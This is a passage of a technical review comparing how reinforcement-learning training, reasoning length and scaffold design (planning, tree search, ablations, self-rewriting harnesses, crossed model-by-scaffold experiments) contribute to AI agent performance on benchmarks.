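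The imitation result and Yue and colleagues' result with DeepSeek-R1 came from very different training material, which may explain why they seem to conflict. Zhai and colleagues built one solution per question from a template, and after training, the number of distinct search sequences the agent produced per question fell from about 40 to 15. A stronger model's own reasoning provides longer and more varied examples. The match between teacher and student may matter too. Cheng and colleagues found that demonstrations written by a Qwen model hurt a Gemma model on every kind of task outside mathematics but helped a smaller Qwen model on some of them.

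Cheng and colleagues also got both outcomes in the ability dispute from a single training method. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems, then allowed up to 1,024 attempts per test problem. In mathematics, training usually raised the single-attempt score and lowered the 1,024-attempt score. On BoxNet, a puzzle that Qwen rarely solved before this training, the single-attempt score rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and the 1,024-attempt score from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training reversed the direction of the change in the 1,024-attempt score on a set of programming contest problems.

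Their explanation is that RL changes how often a model uses each of the strategies it already has. Across 240 questions, the average number of distinct strategies in the compared samples fell from 3.2 to 2.7 after training. However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in 16 attempts by the untrained model, though 16 attempts are too few to show that the untrained model lacked those strategies. In their mathematical model, shifts among existing strategies alone can widen or narrow coverage, depending on whether training boosts or suppresses the rare strategy that a hard problem needs. This mathematical model assumes a fixed set of strategies, so it doesn't show whether RL sometimes creates new ones.

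Zhai and colleagues reach much the same view of the mechanism, though their headline is more optimistic. On the five bridge questions that only the RL-trained agent solved, the starting model often found the first fact but failed to use it properly in the second search. RL made the successful way of continuing more common.

The two sides disagree less about what RL does than about what to call it. A language model gives any text at least a tiny probability, and Yue and colleagues accept that even random typing would solve everything given an astronomical number of attempts. Whether a model "can" solve a problem therefore depends on how many attempts one allows. For agents, the distinction between a new ability and better reliability gets weaker still as tasks grow longer. In the earlier arithmetic, halving the errors per step raised success on 300-step tasks from 0.2% to 5%, which raises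 the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts from 14% to 96%. An evaluator who looked only at whole tasks would call that a new ability, though the agent had only become more reliable at each step.

### What the starting model contributes

If RL mostly makes rare successes common, the result should depend heavily on what the model could do beforehand. *Playing with Fire* (2026), a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, which they have to infer from hints. The study used three scaffolds that showed the model different amounts of the game's state and left it to work out the rest.

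A model with 4 billion parameters made large gains in the information-rich scaffolds it trained in, but the gains did not carry over to a new scaffold that required basic knowledge of the game. Further training in one scaffold sometimes made it worse in another it had trained in earlier. A model with 120 billion parameters, which already played better before training, improved in all the scaffolds held back from its training. The researchers conclude that skill before RL decides whether the gains transfer. But they tested only two models, which differ in size as well as skill, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

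The small model's training did have benefits beyond the exercises themselves. The researchers built a set of 10,000 exercises, called FIREWORKS, in which a model must reconstruct exactly what each player could know about the hidden cards. The small model almost never succeeded at first. After training on these exercises, it wrote longer solutions, and its pass@8 on difficult logic problems unrelated to Hanabi rose from 0.15 to 0.37. Further training on the game raised it to 0.61. The tracking skill still did not carry over directly to a new scaffold. But a model that began with FIREWORKS needed about half as many training steps to reach the same reward when it later learned to track cards and choose moves together.

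The small model's failure to transfer is the important finding for anyone reading a developer's benchmark results, because a company that trains a model inside its own scaffold may measure a gain that partly disappears in other scaffolds. The larger model's result suggests that this risk shrinks as models get stronger, but that result comes from one game.

Shen and colleagues give more systematic evidence about the starting model, because they controlled all of its training in their chess experiments. They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, trained them on worked examples, and then applied RL on puzzles. The better a model predicted human moves after pre-training, the better it did after a given amount of RL. Models with more pre-training also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL computing power.

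This makes it hard to say how much each stage contributes to a trained model's skill. RL added more to a well-prepared model than to a poorly prepared one, just as the repairing scaffold in the earlier arithmetic added more steps to the newer model than to the older one. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of computing power to devote to RL rose from 5% to 32% as total computing power grew. A test of a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems showed the same dependence on pre-training.

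Shen and colleagues could also see which moves RL had changed. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves that had been almost absent and sometimes strengthened wrong ones. RL barely improved the larger models' scores with 16 attempts, and more pre-training often raised those scores further than more RL did.

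### Better training or longer reasoning

RL-trained models usually write much more before they answer, and longer reasoning also raises scores. In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg tried to separate the effect of RL training from that of longer reasoning in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI.

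They measured improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how much more pre-training compute the older model would have needed to match the newer one. To estimate it, they fitted a curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark scores for a family of models. They estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much pre-training compute to match o1, the first widely known reasoning model, on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Across models and benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value near 10.

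Users could run Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with or without extended thinking, which made it possible to separate the effects of training and longer reasoning. Ho and Berg assumed that the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. On that assumption, its gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extended thinking off came from the training, and any further gain with it on came from the longer reasoning. The two gains were roughly equal. Because such gains multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain would be about 3.2 times from each.

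Ho and Berg give reasons for caution, including that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even without extended thinking, wrote two to three times as much text as its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of the gain they credited to training therefore came from longer reasoning. The philosopher Toby Ord corrected for this in October 2025. He used the trend in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against output length to estimate what it would have scored with only as much text as Claude 3.5 Sonnet used. The difference between the two models' scores at that length is the gain from training, and the rest comes from writing more.

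| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition problems) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Ord's correction is sound but limited, and it makes longer reasoning the larger part of the gain on all three tests. It doesn't show that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have gained those 28 points on MATH level 5 just by writing 30 times as much. Ord accepts that the training taught the model to make good use of the extra length. Most of the gain therefore needed both changes, and any split has to assign that joint part to one of them. His calculation is most useful for costs, because a company pays for training once but pays for longer reasoning every time someone uses the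 model. The evidence comes from one pair of models from a single company and from question-and-answer tests, so the proportions could be quite different for an agent that works for hours.

Ord also thinks RL's gains were inexpensive at first because RL used so little computing power that developers could increase it 10 or even 100 times before doubling the cost of training a model. The exact multiple depends on how much RL used to begin with. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), the RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the computing power used for its pre-training, so RL could grow about 29-fold before the total doubled. According to the same study, the computing power used for RL grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3 alone, so the period of inexpensive gains may have been short.

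Each extra unit of RL also buys less than the one before. The study fits scores to an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

C is the computing power spent on RL, R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the value of C that takes the model halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steep the rise is. Different training methods have different ceilings. Over a limited range, the curve looks like a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of C, so each tenfold increase in C adds about the same number of points.

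Cheng and colleagues tested how well these curves predict by fitting both to the first 200 updates of two training runs, then continuing the runs to 350 updates, nearly twice the computing power. The run trained only on mathematics stayed close to the straight line, while the run that also included coding began to level off, as the S-shaped curve predicts. Forecasts held up well for mathematics but were less reliable for coding and planning. Accuracy over a near doubling of computing power is weak evidence that a forecast would hold over a tenfold jump like the one from o1 to o3.

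### Why progress is uneven

The gains from this kind of training have been uneven. Ho and Berg compared reasoning models with their predecessors on all the benchmarks that Epoch AI tracks and found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of them. The tasks that gained little included guessing where a photograph was taken and writing fiction. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but found no speed-up on a fourth, WeirdML V2. That test gives the model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions that recent RL has focused on. But WeirdML scores from before reasoning models cover only about a year, so the analysis could have missed a speed-up.

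The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that RL needs tasks that are "grindable" as well as easy to check automatically. A developer must be able to run a grindable task thousands of times in parallel, from the same starting point, in a simulator that behaves the same way each time. The common explanation covers only the checking: RL needs an automatic check, and code and mathematics are easy to check. Operating a computer through its screen is also easy to check, for example by whether the right item was ordered, but Patel sees much slower progress there than in coding. He attributes the difference to grindability.

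GRPO compares several attempts at one task, so each attempt has to start from the same state. A developer can copy a software project a thousand times and have an agent work on each copy, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents going through its checkout. Ordinary use of a product is a poor substitute because it normally yields one attempt per task, often by an older version of the model.

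For computer use, developers can build imitations of common websites and applications. Patel calls this slow and labour-intensive, but he expects rapid progress once coding agents can build good copies themselves. He thinks other skills will be much harder. Winning a court case, running a business and helping a candidate win an election can each take months or years, and nobody can replay them with one decision changed to see what made the difference. He also gives other reasons for the slow progress in computer use, such as the shortage of good images and video in pre-training, and his essay does not separate their effects from that of grindability.

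How much this limits agents depends on whether skills learned in checkable environments carry over to other environments. Patel says the laboratories are betting that training on millions of checkable tasks across thousands of environments will produce a general ability to plan and recover from mistakes. He considers the question open but leans towards doubt, partly because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has remarked that a model may do worse when its context is longer than those it trained on. Patel admits he may be reading too much into the remark.

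The small experiments mostly support his doubt. Zhai and colleagues trained an agent to search, and its mathematics did not improve. When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma on mathematics, the two models' performance moved in opposite directions on many other tasks. The best evidence against his doubt is the 120-billion-parameter Hanabi model, which transferred what it learned to every setting the researchers tested. But those settings were all versions of one game, which are much more alike than software engineering and politics.

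### What small experiments cannot show

Zhai and colleagues trained their RL agent for about 55 hours on one GPU. DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, roughly 1,800 times as many, and leading companies have since gone well beyond that. Some effects may appear only with that much training. When Yue and colleagues increased the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 32, coverage widened slightly. They left open whether much more training would take the RL-trained model past the untrained one. Cheng and colleagues cite work by another group in which prolonged RL did widen coverage.

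The tasks are also small. Zhai and colleagues' agent searched ten paragraphs in at most five rounds, and most of the other experiments used single answers or short puzzles. None tested whether RL can assign credit across the hundreds of steps that a commercial coding agent may take. None trained one model across thousands of different environments either, so they provide little evidence about the laboratories' main bet.

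Some of the comparisons also can't isolate the effect of RL, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT had already gone through their developers' own post-training. The experiments measure what further RL adds to these models, which may be less than, or different from, what RL adds to a base model.

Shen and colleagues found that better-prepared models gained more from the same RL, and the Hanabi study found that a stronger model transferred more of what it learned. If both patterns hold at much larger scale, small open experiments will tend to understate what RL does for the leading agents, though the size of the error is harder to guess. The companies could check this directly, because they have each model from before and after RL. Ord had to guess that Claude 3.7 Sonnet began as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and outsiders usually can't identify even a likely starting model for later releases,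 which combine several changes.

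## Experiments that change how the agent plans

Studying how an agent plans takes far fewer resources than studying training. A researcher can change an instruction or a short script and rerun the same tasks without changing the model's parameters, even with a closed model. The results need careful interpretation, because most planning methods also make the model write more, and longer reasoning can raise scores by itself.

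### The main methods

In early 2022, researchers at Google found that models solved more multi-step problems when the examples in the prompt showed the intermediate steps. An agent that uses this method, called chain-of-thought prompting, writes an analysis before it chooses an action. Given the login bug, it might write that a session lasting one minute instead of sixty suggests mixed-up units, and then request the file that sets the session length. Since late 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length without such prompts, so they add little to a leading model today.

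A model that only reasons can build a long argument on a false assumption. ReAct, published later in 2022, alternates reasoning with action. The model writes a thought, takes an action, reads the result and uses it to write the next thought. The login bug repair, with its cycle of reading, editing and retesting, followed this pattern. Early ReAct agents needed a prompt that laid out the format, but developers now train models to request tools directly. ReAct has become the standard loop that other methods build on.

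Agents that plan before acting became common in 2023. One call to the model writes a list of steps, and later calls carry them out, sometimes with a cheaper model. The list helps the agent stay focused on a long task, but the model writes it before learning much about the task. A plan based on the login bug report alone would leave out the "remember me" feature.

In older experiments, planning sometimes helped and sometimes made little difference. *Agent S* (2024) describes an agent that operates a computer through its screen, and its success rate fell from 26% to 20% when the researchers removed its planning stage. In *RocqStar* (2025), which covers writing machine-checked proofs, a plan written in a single call was little better than no plan, but a plan that several agents had debated and revised did help. Many current coding agents keep a to-do list that the model rewrites as it works,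 so they don't have to commit to an uninformed plan.

Tree search borrows from programs that play board games. In LATS (Language Agent Tree Search), from 2023, the scaffold stores each point the agent has reached, and the model proposes several next actions from the most promising one. An evaluator rates the results. In LATS the evaluator is the same model, and agreement among its samples also counts towards the rating. The scaffold follows the best-rated option to the end, then uses the outcome to update the ratings along that branch. After a failure, the model also writes a note on what went wrong, for use in later attempts. To choose where to go next, the scaffold computes a score for each branch:

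score = V + w √(ln N / n)

V is the branch's average rating so far, n is the number of visits to it, N is the number of visits to the point it grew from, and w sets how strongly the search favours branches it has barely tried.

Suppose the model proposes three edits for the login bug, w is 1, and the evaluator's first rating counts as one visit. The scaffold tries the best-rated edit first, and the "remember me" test fails. The failure counts as 0, which halves the edit's average to 0.35. The table gives the scores after this failure and after the next one.

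| Proposed edit | Evaluator's rating | Score after first failure | Score after second failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert minutes to seconds everywhere | 0.7 | 1.18 | 1.25 |
| Store 3,600 instead of 60 | 0.6 | 1.78 | 1.20 |
| Convert only in the logout code | 0.2 | 1.38 | 1.47 |

After the first failure, the second edit has the highest score, so the scaffold restores the original project and tries that edit. This fails too, because the "remember me" feature still multiplies the stored number by 60. The third edit now has the highest score, and it passes all the tests. The evaluator had rated it worst, and without the second term in the formula the search would have gone back to the first edit.

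The ordinary loop found this repair on its second try, by reading the failed test. Tree search is useful when a failure reveals less, but it needs a way to return to an earlier state. A scaffold can restore a software project from a copy, but it can't unsend an email. Tree search also depends on how well candidate solutions are scored. *KompeteAI* (2025) tested an agent that builds machine-learning programs for competitions, and removing its scoring model cut the result on recent competitions from 14% to 7.4%. More recent tests by Brilliantov and colleagues on similar work found no significant gain from search procedures with strong models. Models trained to reason at length can now weigh and discard alternatives before they act, which may make search less necessary.

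Self-critique also dates from 2023. In Self-Refine, a model writes a draft, comments on it and revises it. In Reflexion, an agent that fails a task writes down a lesson and reads it before trying again. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) cites an earlier finding that correcting answers without outside feedback can make them worse. A coding agent gets that feedback by running tests.

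Sub-agents save space in a lead agent's context window. The lead gives part of the job to another agent, which has its own window. The sub-agent might read fifty files to find everywhere the program uses the session length, then send back a short list, so the lead's window holds only the list instead of the files. But the sub-agent may not know what the lead has learned, or may leave out something the lead needs.

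A single agent deals with the same limit by summarizing older steps, and it may also keep a file of decisions to consult later. *Data Agents* (2026) describes a memory that keeps only the relevant decisions and results, plus patterns that worked on earlier tasks. Without this memory, the agent did worse on both benchmarks in the study.

Remembering more experience can also hurt an agent's performance. Rodionov had agents solve seven practice mazes before a target maze, all in one continuous run. The practice lowered GPT-5.5's average score on the target maze by 2 to 9 points in all four comparisons. It helped the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at one reasoning setting and had mixed effects at a higher one.

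### Removing one component at a time

An ablation removes one component and reruns the evaluation with everything else unchanged. *Investigating Component Contributions in Multi-Agent ML Systems*, presented at ICML in 2026, describes an unusually large ablation study, with 4,016 completed runs. The researchers built one adjustable agent around DeepSeek-V3.2 and tested it on 100 contests from Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. Seventy-five were past contests from MLE-bench, and the other 25, which the researchers call K-LIVE, were still open to entrants. Each run had 24 hours and one GPU.

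The baseline was a single agent that wrote a program, ran it, read the results and revised it for up to ten rounds. It could also look up documentation and similar solutions.

| Agent | MLE-bench score | K-LIVE percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 52.4% | 81.3 |
| One round, no revision | 18.7% | 47.2 |
| Without looking things up | 41.2% | not tested |
| Baseline plus written plan | 53.1% | 81.9 |
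| Baseline plus structured memory | 53.8% | 82.1 |
| Baseline plus specialised agents | 44.1% | 72.8 |
| Baseline plus plan, memory and specialised agents | 38.7% | 67.4 |

Revision mattered by far the most. The score rose from 18.7% with one round to 38.4% with three and 52.4% with ten, so three rounds reached about three quarters of the ten-round score with a third of the tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write). The plan and the memory made no statistically significant difference. Splitting the work among an explorer, a builder and an evaluator lowered the score by more than 8 points on both sets of contests. Planning didn't make up for fewer rounds either, since adding a plan to three rounds lowered the score by 1.6 points.

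These results agree with those of Brilliantov and colleagues on the value of running code and seeing errors, but they cover a single model, and their precision is doubtful. Sixteen configurations with three runs per contest should have produced about 4,700 runs, so roughly 15% are missing, and the averages would be biased if failures were more common in the complicated agents. In addition, a configuration with plan, memory and specialised agents scored 43.1%, while the "all components" agent, which has the same components as described, scored 38.7%. Either the two differ in some other way or chance can move a score by 4 points, which is several times the apparent effect of planning. The drop from removing revision is much too large to be explained by chance variation of that size.

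Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five components: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. The components were all instructions or simple software around the model. The first test, HotpotQA, has questions that need facts from more than one article, and answers are scored from 0 to 1 by word overlap with the right answer. The second, GSM8K, has school mathematics problems.

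With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, an agent with tool use alone averaged 0.233 on HotpotQA over ten repetitions, while the agent with all five components averaged 0.177, about a quarter lower. On GSM8K, the best combination was tools, structured reasoning and reflection, which scored 43%, compared with 24% for all five components and 22% for tools alone. Reflection raised the HotpotQA score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model but lowered the smaller model's. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the strongest model, tool use alone and all five components scored almost the same.

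Liu also calculated each component's Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. It averages what a component adds over every order in which someone could have assembled the agent:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [ f(earlier components + i) − f(earlier components) ]

Here f is the score of an agent with the given components. The values always add up to the difference between the full agent's score and the bare model's, whereas the attempts to split gains between training and longer reasoning left part of the gain unassigned. On HotpotQA, tool use raised the score by 0.177 on average and planning lowered it by 0.029. But the average gives equal weight to orders of adding components that produce agents nobody would build, such as ones that plan and reflect without any tools.

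Liu calls the effect cross-component interference, but Liu's regression suggests that most of the loss on HotpotQA came from components that were unhelpful in nearly any combination, rather than from interactions between components. A model that gave each component a fixed value, regardless of which others were present, explained 92% of the variation in the 32 averages, and adding terms for pairs made its predictions worse.

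The finding that some smaller set always matched or beat the full agent is also weaker than it sounds, because with 31 alternatives, luck alone will usually put one ahead. The ten repetitions are better evidence, but they cover only one small model on one test. The scaffolds may have been poor, since Meta reported about 84% for the same 8-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with ordinary chain-of-thought prompts, nearly twice Liu's best score. Liu's limit of 256 tokens per step may have cut reasoning short.

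By contrast, papers that introduce a new agent usually report that every component helps. *Living-Harness Is an Interactive-Agent Evolver* (2026) reports an average of 83.1 for the complete system and 77.3 without its memory. In *AblateCell* (2026), an agent that reproduces and dissects biology software succeeded 88.9% of the time when planning and execution were separate, and 65.4% when they were not.

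The difference probably comes from where the experiments start. When engineers develop a system with all its parts in place, they tune the parts to work together, so removing one without retuning the rest hurts performance. The ICML study and Liu started from a simpler system and added standard parts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an ablation result holds only for the configuration tested. Neither kind of experiment measures a component's value in general.

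### Teams of agents that learned to delegate

The ICML study's specialised agents had fixed roles and had not been trained to work together. DeepSeek's (2026) technical report on the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash describes a different arrangement, in which a lead agent decides when to create teammates. These may start with an empty context or a copy of the lead's. They edit the same project, send each other messages and keep a shared task list.

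DeepSeek trained the model for this with reinforcement learning. The reward combined task success, a bonus for delegating and communicating, and a time penalty. The penalty counted only the longest chain of steps in which each had to wait for the one before, so work done in parallel added nothing to it.

On ProgramBench, where agents rebuild whole programs, DeepSeek counted an attempt as a success if it scored at least 95% on hidden tests. With a one-hour deadline, the team of agents succeeded in 13.6% of attempts and the single agent in 12.8%. With eight hours, the team succeeded in 30.0% and the single agent in 20.4%. On a second set of long software tasks, the team scored 32.9% after 20 hours, compared with 28.2% for the single agent.

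DeepSeek calls these results preliminary. It compared the strongest team it had observed with the strongest single agent available, and matched them on time but not on computing power. A team working in parallel can use several times as much computation by the same deadline. That helps a user in a hurry, but the comparison doesn't establish that dividing the work is a better way to plan.

### Varying only reasoning effort

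DeepSeek's report also has some of the clearest public evidence on reasoning effort, because it varies the setting on one set of parameters. During reinforcement learning, the prompt contained an effort level b between 1 and 100, and the training subtracted a penalty for long reasoning from the reward:

penalty = k(b) × ℓ / L, where k(b) = k₀ e^(−(b − b₀)/τ)

ℓ is the length of the reasoning in tokens, L is a reference length, b₀ is the lowest effort level used in training, and k₀ and τ are constants. The penalty also had an upper limit. At high effort k(b) is small, so long reasoning costs the model little. Training compared each attempt only with others at the same effort level.

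Under this reward, the model does best to stop when one more token would raise its chance of success by less than the penalty for writing it. If the benefit of further tokens decays exponentially, with a constant s for how slowly, then the best length is

ℓ* ≈ constant + (s/τ) × (b − b₀)

Length should therefore rise linearly with the effort level, and faster on problems where extra thought keeps helping. DeepSeek gives this as a reason for choosing an exponential penalty but doesn't claim that real lengths follow it exactly.

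| Benchmark | Pass rate at effort 25 | Pass rate at effort 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight reasoning benchmarks | 67.1% | 76.3% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 66.0% | 74.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 82.4% | 90.6% |

The higher setting produced about 2.5 times as much text. Effort levels between 60 and 80 reached most of the maximum accuracy with less than half the tokens. The last step up to 100 made agents' runs 1.6 to 1.8 times as long but added very little accuracy.

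The average over eight benchmarks hides large differences. On MathArena Apex, a set of very hard competition problems, the pass rate rose from 25.3% to 65.6%, which accounts for more than half of the total gain. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions where the model already scored about 90%, the pass rate rose by 1.3 points. Extra reasoning helps most on problems that are hard for the model but within its ability.

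The curves for agents are less regular than DeepSeek's main text suggests. In the report's appendix, which plots them for three scaffolds, output always grew with effort, but pass rates levelled off or dipped at intermediate settings in most plots. An agent can use the extra text to pursue a wrong approach or to check work that was already right.

DeepSeek trained the model to be brief at low effort, so the low end of these curves reflects more than the same reasoning cut short. The model has presumably learned which steps to skip, and one without that training might lose more performance at the same length. The curves show what a user gains by turning up the effort setting on this model, and outsiders can check them because its weights are public.

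### Scaffolds that software rewrites

People write most scaffolds by hand and may have to readjust them for each new model. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had agents make the adjustments. They kept the model fixed at GPT-5.4 and began with a scaffold that gave it only a command line. In each round, the agent attempted all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 at least twice. A second agent read the records and reported why attempts had failed. A third edited the scaffold's files and predicted which tasks each edit would fix and which it might break. The next round tested those predictions, and the system reversed edits that had failed.

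After ten rounds and about 32 hours, the pass rate had risen from 69.7% to 77.0%. OpenAI's Codex scaffold scored 71.9% with the same model. Two other human-designed scaffolds, Terminus-2 and OpenCode, scored 62.9% and 47.2%, below the bare command line that Lin and colleagues started from.

Lin and colleagues added each change to the starting scaffold on its own. The new tools, the long-term memory and the code that runs between model calls each improved the score, but the rewritten instructions lowered it. A rival method that only accumulated written advice also ended slightly below the starting point, at 68.9%. The gains from the individual changes did not sum when the changes were combined. On the 30 hardest tasks, the memory alone did better than Codex, but the complete scaffold did slightly worse.

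The headline gain is about six and a half tasks out of 89. Lin and colleagues developed and scored the scaffold on the same tasks and reported the best of ten rounds, so some of the gain is probably luck or adaptation to those tasks. *Harness-Delta Attribution* found this kind of overfitting in most of the searches it examined. Knowledge of the benchmark may also have leaked in through an agent that looked at public coding agents for ideas in the first round. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) switched that agent off in its own tests, on the grounds that it brings in scaffolds already fitted to the benchmark.

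Lin and colleagues checked for overfitting in two ways. The finished scaffold raised the scores of three models from other companies on the Terminal-Bench tasks by 5.1 to 10.1 points, so its benefit was not limited to GPT-5.4. On SWE-bench Verified, which was not used to develop the scaffold, it raised GPT-5.4's pass rate from 75.2% to 75.6%, or two tasks out of 500, while using 12% fewer tokens. The reduction in tokens is useful, but a gain of two tasks is almost no evidence of greater ability on new kinds of task.

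*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) let the supervising agent change the model as well as the scaffold. After each run, the supervising agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose between editing the scaffold and training a small set of parameters added to the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The tasks were classifying Chinese criminal cases under 191 charges, speeding up a program that runs on GPUs, and removing noise from biological data. In all three, scaffold edits followed by training beat scaffold edits alone.

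Accuracy on the legal task rose from 13.5% to 50.0% after the scaffold edits and to 70.1% after training. The scaffold edits turned the agent into a conventional text classifier that counts character sequences, and training rewarded the model for writing better classification scripts, so very little of the gain came from planning. Hebbar and colleagues also describe scoring those scripts on the test cases during training. If the final figure comes from the same cases, part of the 20-point gain from training reflects fitting the test.

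The design leaves out one comparison that would have helped. To measure the interaction effect between scaffold and training, a researcher needs four scores:

interaction = (both − scaffold only) − (training only − neither)

Hebbar and colleagues report no score for training alone. Without the improved scaffold, training might have added 20 points, 40, or none. The experiment therefore shows that both changes were useful in sequence, but not whether either made the other more useful.

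### How much planning the model now does itself

Reasoning before acting and alternating thought with action are now almost entirely built into the trained model. Explicit planning seems to be heading there too, since adding a planning step made no measurable difference to DeepSeek-V3.2 in the ICML study. Delegation is at an earlier stage, and DeepSeek had to reward its model for delegating. Software outside the model still handles much of the record-keeping, checking of results and deciding when to start again, and it is less clear whether strong models still need that help.

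*Disentangling Agent Self-Evolution* suggests that mid-range models benefit most from improvements to their scaffold. The paper separates the skill of improving a scaffold from the ability to benefit from one. Edits by Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, produced about the same gains as edits by Claude Opus 4.6. Weak models gained little from any of the edits because they ignored the new parts of the scaffold or followed them inconsistently. The strongest models also gained less than the mid-range ones.

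Rodionov's October 2026 study tested some of the strongest publicly available models on ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual puzzle games without instructions, so an agent has to discover the rules by playing. The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how many actions it needs compared with people. Rodionov built an agent on Codex that he could use unchanged on quite different tasks, then compared four versions of it on the 25 public games.

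The first version's prompt told the model to continue until it had finished. The second told it to continue only while it was confident, and otherwise to stop and report the difficulty. Nobody read the reports; a script just reminded the model of its goal and told it to go on. The third added one rule specific to these games, that a script would restart a level after the game was lost. The fourth, an agent Rodionov had designed for ARC-AGI-3, also sorted its records by level and attempt and had to keep a written account of how the game worked.

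| Model and reasoning setting | General agent | Told to stop and report | With scripted restarts | Designed for the games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6% | 34.9% | 45.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5% | 52.4% | 61.4% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8% | 77.3% | 84.6% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6% | 91.0% | 93.3% | 97.9% |

The general guidance added between 1.4 and 7.3 points. Raising the reasoning setting by one level added far more, 23 points for GPT-5.5 and 19 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The guidance also raised the average score in seven of eight comparisons on a set of maze games that Rodionov had not used to develop it. On Terminal-Bench, the changes were small and went in both directions.

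The scripted restarts are the most informative change because they gave the model no new information. The general agent's instructions already included a rule for when to restart a level, and it was able to do so. Letting a script make the decision still closed between a third and three fifths of the remaining gap to the specialised agent. Having the rule was evidently not enough for the model to apply it reliably over a long run. The rest of the specialised agent's advantage also came from things the general agent could have done itself, such as organising its records and writing its own account of the game.

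With stronger models, the lead of game-specific control over the stop-and-report version shrank in points but grew as a share of the points that version missed. The lead fell from about 18 points with GPT-5.5 to 15 and then 7 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of missing points that the specialised agent recovered rose from 28% with GPT-5.5 at the high setting to 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum. This share is closer to the error rates that determine how long a task an agent can finish, and by that measure even the strongest model Rodionov tested had not made the scaffold redundant.

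These are averages of two or three passes through 25 games, and Rodionov doesn't claim statistical significance. The better agents also used more computation in every row, so some of the gain may come from extra reasoning rather than better control. The specialised agent cost about four and a half times as much as the stop-and-report version with GPT-5.5 at the high setting, but only about one and a half times as much with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum.

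## Experiments that run the same models in different scaffolds

Rodionov ran two models in the same four versions of his agent, a small example of a crossed design, in which researchers run every model in every scaffold on the same tasks. Unlike an ablation on one model or a comparison of two commercial agents, a crossed design can separate each model's average contribution across scaffolds, each scaffold's average contribution across models, and the interaction effect, which depends on the particular pairing.

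### Splitting a grid of scores

Let B be the score of one model in one scaffold. It breaks into four terms:

B = overall average + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction

A model's effect is its average score across all scaffolds minus the overall average, and a scaffold's effect is its average score across all models minus the overall average. The interaction is what remains of a model's score in a given scaffold after subtracting the overall average and both effects.

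Variance measures how widely numbers are spread, as the average squared distance from their mean. When every model runs in every scaffold, the variance of the scores splits exactly into three parts:

Var(B) = Var(model effects) + Var(scaffold effects) + Var(interactions)

Zhang and colleagues used this split to test their claim that the scaffold often matters more than the model when models of similar ability work on long tasks. They ran GPT-5.4 and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, twice in each of three scaffolds. Every agent had at most 50 steps.

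The minimal scaffold kept the whole history in the model's input, passed on raw error messages and never retried a failed tool call. The improved scaffold summarised older steps, offered fewer tools with shorter descriptions, and retried after certain failures. The full scaffold did everything the improved one did and also checked each step, looked for repeated actions and could return to an earlier state. The table gives the pass rates, averaged over the two runs.

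| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% | 57.2% |
| Average | 53.2% | 58.0% | 63.2% | 58.1% |

The full scaffold's average score is 5.1 points above the overall average, and GLM-5.1's average is 0.1 points above it. If these differences simply added up, with no interaction between model and scaffold, GLM-5.1 would have scored 63.2% in the full scaffold. It scored 65.5%, an interaction of +2.3 points. The same calculation gives 62.2% for Kimi K2.6, which scored 60.5%, an interaction of −1.7 points.

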